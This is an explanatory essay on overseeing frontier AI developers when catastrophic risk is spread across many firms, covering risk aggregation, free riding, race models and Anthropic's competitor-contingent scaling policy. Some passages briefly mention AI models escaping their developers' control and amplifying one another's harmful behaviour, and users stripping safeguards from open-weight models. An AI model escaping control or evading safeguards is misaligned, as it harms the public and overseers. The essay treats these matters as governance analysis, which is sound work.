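# Monitoring companies that develop dangerous technologies when no single firm is the main offender

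## How risk adds up across many developers

Some companies make products that could do great harm to people who never bought them, such as chemicals, nuclear power and, more recently, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Monitoring these companies means finding out how much danger each one creates and what it does to limit that danger, so that someone can step in when it does too little. This is easiest when a single firm causes most of the danger, because inspectors, courts and campaigners know where to look and can deal with most of the problem by succeeding with that firm. It is much harder when the danger comes from many firms at once and stopping any one of them changes little.

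Economists call this sort of harm an externality because it falls on people other than the one who decides. One polluter on a river creates an externality just as ten do. But the number of firms affects how their risks combine into the total the public faces, and how much a regulator gains by acting on one of them.

### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It defines developers as companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing model can do, which excludes companies that only build products on somebody else's model.

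Legislators have preferred a proxy that is easier to check, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). This proxy can become less reliable. Brundage and colleagues point out that initial training now explains less of a model's ability than it did, because developers get more out of later rounds of training and the computing power used while the model runs.

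Only a few companies are at the very front of AI development. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, also includes Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in its estimates of chip use, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million standard Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million, with the other three in between.

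The one-year rule makes the list longer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report from a meeting in Singapore, put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Many of the strongest come from China, where Gul finds that dozens of companies can build competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Alibaba, Z.ai, Baidu, OpenAI and Google released new models in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by China's state news agency. Other countries matter much less so far. France has Mistral, but Poleg finds, in a chart of Epoch AI's data, that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

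A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025; Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral were not among them. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on what users can ask for or protection against theft. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, property loss, disruption of critical infrastructure or infringement of rights. An external audit is an examination of a firm's safety claims by an outside party with access to non-public evidence.

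### Ten firms, two industries

Suppose that ten firms each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that their failures are independent. The chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. Making one firm perfectly safe, which no real regulator could expect to do, would lower that only to about 8.6%. Halving the risk at all ten would lower it to about 4.9%, about the same as making five firms perfectly safe.

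If one firm carries a 9% risk and the other nine carry 0.07% each, the total is again about 9.6%, but here fixing the 9% firm alone nearly solves the problem.

| Total yearly risk | Ten firms at 1% | One firm at 9%, nine at 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| After perfecting the riskiest firm | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| After perfecting one of the others | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| After halving the risk at every firm | 4.9% | 4.8% |

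The bottom row matters most for monitoring. A measure that halves risk everywhere works about equally well in both industries, so a regulator can adopt it without knowing which industry it faces. Targeting a single firm reduces risk greatly in the lopsided industry, but only if the regulator knows which firm to target. A regulator that picked at random would cut total risk by about one percentage point on average in either industry.

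The regulator can't tell from a clean record which of the two industries it is overseeing, because both have a 90% chance of getting through any one year without a catastrophe and about a 37% chance of getting through ten. The 1% figure is invented. Nobody has a good estimate of the true figure for any developer because, as Williams and colleagues note, catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little data.

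The 9.6% figure also assumes that the firms fail independently, but real developers copy one another's methods. In the extreme case, all ten rely on the same technique for keeping their models under control, and the technique has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The firms then fail together or not at all, so the chance of any catastrophe drops from 9.6% to 1%. But the expected number of failures per year is still one tenth, because any failure now involves all ten firms. Making one firm perfectly safe no longer lowers the chance of a catastrophe while the other nine still depend on the technique, so the useful thing to inspect is the technique.

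Firms can also copy one another's lapses. Several safety frameworks allow a company to weaken its mitigations if a rival has already done so, and Williams and colleagues worry that one defection could trigger many others at once. If one firm's lapse led all ten to let their risk rise from 1% to 2%, the total would rise to about 18%. Williams and colleagues also suggest that several models that had escaped their developers' control might amplify one another's harmful behaviour, in which case two risks of 1% would add up to more than 2%.

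### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Small independent risks nearly add up, so ten risks of 1% each give a total risk of about 9.6%. Other dangers combine differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways that individual contributions can determine the level of a shared good. If firm i puts in effort x_i, everyone's safety may depend on the sum x_1 + … + x_n, on the smallest x_i (the weakest link) or on the largest (the best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city under attack. Its defence may depend on the combined labour of everyone building the wall, on the height of the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

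The total harm from everyday accidents is the sum of the harm each company causes. When a model gives dangerous health advice or helps someone attempt suicide, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, as Williams and colleagues observe. A company with a tenth of the users and a model of average quality causes roughly a tenth of this harm. If it fixes its model, it eliminates that share regardless of what its rivals do.

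The risk of deliberate misuse depends mostly on the model with the weakest safeguards. If the filters on ten models stop 50%, 55%, and so on up to 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, an attacker who knows these figures will use the model at 50%. Better filters on the other nine would not reduce the attacker's chance of success, and perfect filters on the weakest would only send the attacker to the model at 55%. A firm with very few customers, which therefore contributes very little to everyday accidents, can account for all of the misuse risk as long as its filters are the weakest.

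Varian shows that when the firm that finds care most expensive sets the level of care for every firm, having more firms makes things worse, provided they differ. A larger group is more likely to include a firm that finds care very expensive. If the firms are identical, their number makes no difference.

Open-weight models are probably the weakest link, because users can remove their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that such models are involved in many misuse incidents. Freely available tools may have a similar effect. In November 2026 the College Board, which runs American university entrance tests, confirmed that hackers had broken into its systems, and Xinhua reports that investigators suspect they used an open-source AI tool called ARTEX. If a tool of that kind works with several models, its user can choose the most compliant one.

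The weakest-link picture is only approximate. It depends on attackers knowing which model is weakest and being able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues question both assumptions. An attacker may just use the best-known model, in which case that model's filters still matter.

Undiscovered flaws in widely used software are a best-shot problem: once one developer's system has found a flaw and the software's maintainers have repaired it, everyone is protected, and a second discovery adds nothing. The stakes have risen quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Paying for one excellent effort may do a lot to reduce this danger, whereas penalising laggards does little. Firms also have the most reason to leave the work to others when a problem is of this kind. *An Experimental Evaluation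 of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in the laboratory.

### What "no main offender" can mean

The phrase covers at least three situations, and they call for different responses.

Every firm may carry about the same share of the danger, as in the industry where ten firms each pose a 1% risk. Even a regulator with perfect information would then have no main offender to single out, and rules would achieve little unless they covered the whole industry.

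The shares of risk may instead be very unequal, but outsiders cannot measure them. There is then a main offender, but nobody can identify it, so the situation looks to observers exactly like one with equal shares. This seems to be the best description of frontier AI at present.

Computing power differs almost threefold among the five American labs, and outside groups give developers very different safety grades, but neither measures risk. The direct evidence is patchy. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no Chinese system that had gone through third-party testing before release. Better information would be especially useful here because finding the firm with the 9% risk would change what a regulator should do.

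Finally, the harm may arise only from several firms' products in combination. Two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone, so each developer could correctly find its own model acceptable even if the pair is dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a broader class of systemic risks that can occur without any single AI system behaving badly, such as mass unemployment or a flood of generated text that makes truth hard to tell from fiction. Inspecting firms one by one, however thoroughly, would miss harms like these, so someone has to look at their products together.

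### The problem of many hands

When each firm's share of a risk is small, unknown or harmless on its own, it is hard to say who is responsible for the total. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. This is known as the problem of many hands, and it also exists inside AI companies. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) traces it through the making of a machine-learning system, where different people may frame the problem, train the candidate models, choose the measure of success and monitor the result.

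When many people contribute to an outcome, blame usually falls on whoever is at the top or on the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both approaches distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed to keep assessing individuals. In his view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

A common excuse is that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and then no one is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore amends the test for causes so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome if no other sufficient act had been present.

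Thompson was writing about people in organisations, whereas frontier developers are rival companies with no common superior. But a developer makes the same excuse when it argues that a competitor would have released an equally dangerous model. How far this excuse is true depends on how the risks combine. It is false in the ten-firm example, because each firm's 1% risk is separate and disappears if that firm becomes safe. For misuse the excuse is partly true, since an attacker who fails with one model may well succeed with another, so the amended test is needed there.

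Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that a stricter definition of responsibility can leave nobody to blame. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant. If a factory is responsible only when it could have prevented the harm by its own choice, whatever the other did, then neither is responsible even when both discharge the pollutant.

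Thompson's most practical advice is to describe the outcome narrowly. Even if no one can say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, it may be quite easy to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Thompson also argues that executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff were under pressure to finish quickly. For AI, this suggests monitoring what each developer does, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised, since that is observable long before anyone can divide up the blame for a catastrophe.

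The Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Four years later, according to Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, investigations and lawsuits had not fully settled which of the several companies and individuals were responsible. Thompson concedes that even a complete list of individual faults can look small beside the damage. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers in advance, who must watch for structural defects and correct them or recommend changes, and who take the blame if they fail to. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people tend to get inside knowledge from friends in the organisation they are overseeing.

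An industry's overseer would have to monitor the total risk as well as the risk from each company. Williams and colleagues describe how several companies might each reasonably judge their own small increase in risk acceptable, while the total kept growing and no regulator or other body tracked it.

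## Why each firm does less for safety than all would want

Companies often don't keep the industry's total risk down voluntarily, which leaves more for an overseer to do. The standard economic explanation is that a company that adopts a safeguard pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose that each of five firms can adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 3. Each adoption saves every firm 1, perhaps because a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all, and saves the public 5. A firm that adopts the safeguard pays 3 and gets 1 back, so it loses 2 whatever the other four do. No firm adopts it, even though each adoption would leave the industry better off by 2 (five savings of 1, less the cost of 3) and society, including the public, better off by 7.

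If all five firms adopted the safeguard, each would be 2 better off than if none did. But a firm that then dropped its safeguard would be 4 better off than with no adopters, because it would still get 1 from each of the other four and pay nothing. Benefiting from others' efforts without sharing the cost is called free riding. It creates a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted but each has reason not to act alone. A single owner of all five firms would not have this problem, since each safeguard would cost it 3 and save it 5.

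An agreement among the firms would be enough here, but it would not secure every safeguard worth having. If the safeguard cost 6, each adoption would leave the industry 1 worse off but society 4 better off. The firms would reject it even if they trusted one another completely, and only someone acting for the public would have a reason to insist on it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

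How far trust can help depends on what a firm would do if it were sure that its rivals were being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by cutting corners whatever its rival does. In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, it prefers safety if the rival is safe too. The two games can look almost identical:

| Choices of two firms | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
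| Both safe | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both fast | 2 each | 2 each |
| One safe, one fast | 0 for the safe firm, 5 for the fast one | 0 for the safe firm, 3 for the fast one |

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in what a fast firm gets when its rival is safe. Suppose a firm in the assurance game thinks its rival will choose safety with probability p. Its expected payoff is 4p from choosing safety and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from going fast. It chooses safety only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means it must think the rival more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from going fast is 2 + 3p. Safety would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability, so the firm goes fast however much it trusts its rival.

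Two firms in the assurance game may therefore both go fast only because neither is sure of the other. Credible information can solve this, because neither firm wants to drop its safeguards once an inspector whom both believe has confirmed that the other is keeping its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that learned this about its rival would still gain by dropping its safeguards, so information has to come with penalties. A penalty of more than 1 for going fast turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 2 makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does.

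The more rivals a firm has, the more it must trust each one before it chooses to be safe. If a single fast rival would leave a safe firm with nothing, and the payoffs otherwise stay the same, the firm must be two-thirds sure that all its rivals are safe. With four rivals who decide independently, it must think each is about 90% likely to be safe, and with nine, about 96%.

Nobody knows whether frontier developers face a prisoner's dilemma or some other game, and the answer may vary by safeguard. A test that delays every release by six months is more likely to create a prisoner's dilemma than one that takes a weekend.

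Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race behave as they would in an assurance game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

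Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although they had expected the higher risk to make people more careful. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices, but an unsafe move by a rival raised the odds that a player's next move would be unsafe by roughly 80% in their fullest statistical model. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was only just significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis.

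These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer puts other people at risk. Still, if executives behave like the players, proof that rivals are being careful might do more to encourage caution than another warning about the danger.

### What a race adds

In the free-riding example, a firm skips the safeguard only to save its cost. In a race, a firm may also win the market by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then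 works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

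When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, where n is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, so each loses less by cutting safety.

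Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is more likely with more teams, even though only the winner can cause one. The extra danger comes entirely from how competition changes the winner's behaviour, so it is separate from the risk that adds up across ten firms.

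More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't lower its safety level in response to a narrow lead.

Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When the importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge, though the risk is still lowest when teams know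 no one's capability, including their own.

The kind of information therefore matters to anyone who monitors developers. News that a rival has kept its safeguards can make a firm more willing to keep its own, while news that the rival is two weeks from a better model may make it less willing. However, the theoretical model describes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new models every few months.

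*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept an extra month's delay if it removed at least about 0.25 percentage points of risk (strictly, of cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when both are small). When they race, they accept the same delay only if it removes at least 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because a lab that arrives early takes business from its rivals.

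In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field after 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Removing only the competition for the prize would lower the chance from 75% to 12%. Keeping that competition but making each lab count all the danger from its own research would lower it to 33%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five.

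None of these is a forecast. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, as that scenario assumes. The prize's large role is therefore partly a result of these assumptions. The more useful lesson is that free riding and the prize make each other worse, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm it adds is more willing to take risks for any reward.

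Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Requiring all three labs to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, up from 5%, would cut the risk from 75% to about 54%. The labs would respond by spending more on capability research, which would undo some of the benefit. Six companies accepted safety audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan doubts that the accord will slow the race, because it does not limit how fast they move.

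Gan seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues on openness because they consider different kinds of it. In the older model, teams learn how close their rivals are but can't use their discoveries, whereas Gan's labs share the discoveries themselves, so no one can get ahead. Gan argues that if every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan accepts that real labs publish late, withhold some findings and have foreign competitors who would also read the results.

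### What makes cooperation likelier

If payoffs and mistrust cause the problem, both can be changed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five factors that make a firm more willing to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too. These are high trust, a large benefit from mutual cooperation (shared upside), a small loss from cooperating alone (low exposure), a small gain from not cooperating when others do (low advantage), and a bad outcome if no one cooperates (shared downside).

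Trust is the probability p in the assurance game, and the other four factors are its four payoffs. The effect of each is easy to work out:

| Factor | Change in the assurance game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both safe pays 5 instead of 4 | 1/2 instead of 2/3 |
| Low exposure | Being the only safe firm pays 1 instead of 0 | 1/2 instead of 2/3 |
| Low advantage | Being the only fast firm pays 2 instead of 3 | 1/2 instead of 2/3 |
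| Shared downside | Both fast pays 1 instead of 2 | 1/2 instead of 2/3 |

A regulator who faces an assurance game can therefore work on whichever payoff is easiest to change. A prisoner's dilemma leaves the regulator fewer options. As long as a firm gets 5 for moving fast while its rival is safe, but only 4 when both are safe, cushioning the careful firm or making mutual recklessness worse will not keep both firms safe. This fits Askell and colleagues' observation that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. They add that rivals who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which may make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

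They propose four strategies. The first is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that firms' interests conflict more than they do. The second is joint research on problems like safety testing, within the limits of competition law. The third is for developers to open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in small steps so that no firm has much to gain by backing out at any one of them. The fourth is to use rewards and punishments, which could include early access to new computing hardware, public criticism or legal penalties.

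Scrutiny matters most for monitoring. Askell and colleagues point out that some parties have resisted strict rules on autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody could check whether others were complying. A government or company that says this may just want an excuse, but a reliable way of checking would at least remove it.

Firms that cooperate in this way, for example by agreeing on a minimum amount of testing, can still compete on price and quality, which benefits customers. The paper tests none of its strategies, so it is more useful as a list of things to try than as evidence that they work. It also treats firms as either cooperating or defecting, although real firms cooperate to varying degrees and may disagree about what they promised.

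### Customers, competition and courts

One objection is that drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues make this comparison and think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If buyers prefer safe products and can recognise them, a careless company loses sales.

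Competition may even make firms more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each business over a fee, and each business decides how much safety training to add before competing for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the business money, and more training makes them rarer.

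Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. In Tsoy's formulas, when five businesses sell moderately similar products, one that cuts its own accident costs gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry does, because its rivals lose the difference. But fierce competition also lowers profits, which reduces the gain from safety.

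A frontier developer's safety training benefits all of its business customers at once. They would be willing to pay for more of it as a group, but each negotiates its own fee. Because of this collective action problem, the developer has to bargain for its share of the benefit and may spend too little on safety. Tsoy suggests that having several developers would lower fees without changing how much they spend on safety, provided that customers can't easily switch between them.

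In the model, a legal minimum for safety raises spending if it is higher than the level the developer would choose on its own, though a very strict minimum could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The result is encouraging for everyday accidents whose cost falls on the business that caused them. It doesn't apply to the safeguard in the free-riding example, where the firm that pays gets only a tenth of the benefit and the rest goes to its rivals and the public.

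Customers can't do much about harm to others, and they may not be able to judge the product anyway. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the first serious failure is irreversible. Bystanders also face risks from products they didn't choose. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that put pedestrians at risk as well as buyers.

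Liability can protect bystanders, but only up to what a company is able to pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $1 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit would give it about a hundredth of the incentive it ought to have to prevent the damage.

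When a developer bears only part of the losses from a catastrophe, safety work can increase the danger to the public by making a risky model profitable to release. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the dangerous valley. Suppose that releasing a model earns its developer 10, and that a catastrophe would cost the developer 50 and everyone else 450. The developer will release the model once the risk is below 20%. Even if the developer's profit counts in full as a benefit to society, release is worthwhile overall only if the risk is below 2%. Safety work that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% therefore does harm, because it leads the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator can block a release that is profitable but too risky for the public.

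### Talk of a race and slow drift

Another criticism is that the race may exist partly because people say it does. In the assurance game, a firm that thinks its rival is 70% likely to choose safety will choose safety too. If speeches about an all-out race lower that estimate to 60%, the firm will go fast, even though the payoffs haven't changed. Its rival then has good reason to go fast as well, which creates the race the speeches described. Askell and colleagues similarly warn about hostile rhetoric, and say that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can have the same effect.

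The argument also suits anyone who would rather not slow down. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the objection that a lab that holds back may lose its lead to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn of losing ground to competitors. It also predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would deprive firms of the information they need to trust one another.

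Being first may also be worth less than racers think. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If developers came to believe this, they would have less reason to cut corners. But changing beliefs has limited effect, because in a true prisoner's dilemma firms have a reason to go fast even when they all talk cooperatively.

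Firms may also cut corners without deciding to. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that organisations under pressure drift into danger by small steps, each of which seems reasonable to the people who take it. Engineers had recorded damage to seals on space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until those who wanted to wait had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

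Competition can start this process. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software to compensate. Over time, Boeing gave the software more power over the plane while letting it rely on a single sensor. The software contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them well, so the cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster.

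If drift is common among AI developers, better incentives will not be enough. A manager who believes a model is safe will not think the company is cutting corners or risking a penalty, so someone outside the company has to examine the evidence.

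## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

In an assurance game, a firm is willing to be careful as long as it expects its rivals to be careful too. It can put this in writing by promising a safeguard if other firms adopt something similar. A safety promise whose content depends on what rivals do is a competitor-contingent commitment. It protects a firm from being the only careful one but, depending on the wording, may also let the firm do less whenever a rival does less.

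A company that wants to do less about safety can appeal to marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds compared with a stated baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, the models of some past year, or whatever rivals already sell. The choice matters a great deal because a model may give a terrorist far more help than a search engine would, yet add almost no risk if the baseline includes a rival's equally helpful model.

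### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It tied safeguards to capabilities. For example, a model able to help with biological weapons would need stronger filters and better protection against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took that as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

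Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and colleagues trace it to the 2023 version, in which the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception became much broader in October 2024, when Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

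In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the implied pause with two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other sets out what it thinks all frontier developers would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, which it does not promise to do alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this division:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
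|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them | A strong argument that neither misuse nor theft of the model makes catastrophe much likelier |
| Helping well-funded teams develop new weapons | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise governments | The same argument, but covering stronger attackers, probably including some states |
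| Automating AI research | Security research, full records of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and public reports | A strong argument that covers the most powerful states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic justifies the division as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, so the world might end up less safe. Anthropic says this scenario has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

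The argument for making safety commitments depend on what rivals do fits misuse better than loss of control. The weakest filters matter most for misuse, whereas a developer that pauses removes its own share of the danger of losing control, unless its pause makes the others race harder. Yet Anthropic keeps its weapons filters whatever its rivals do and attaches conditions to its strongest promises about automated research.

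A better explanation is how much each measure would disrupt development. The filters already exist, whereas Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought that protecting models against state-backed attackers within two years would mean pausing development or nearly pausing it, perhaps for years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Karnofsky (2026) allows that this might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry did the same, but finds that implausible. Karnofsky also does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's own reasoning.

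It was also hard to prove how dangerous a model was. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected its thresholds to build agreement about when AI was becoming dangerous, but they turned out to be ambiguous. It switched on stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large trial. A company in that position has good reason to be cautious but little evidence to persuade others.

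### Anthropic's three conditional promises

Appendix A of the policy covers three cases in which rivals' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current.

| Case | Trigger | Evidence needed | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors' progress | Argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while the lead lasts |
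| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about every one of them | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that mitigation | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

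There is a large gap between these cases. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. It only has to copy safeguards it can afford. The collective-action argument is about exactly this kind of close race with one careless competitor, and here the policy leaves any delay to Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

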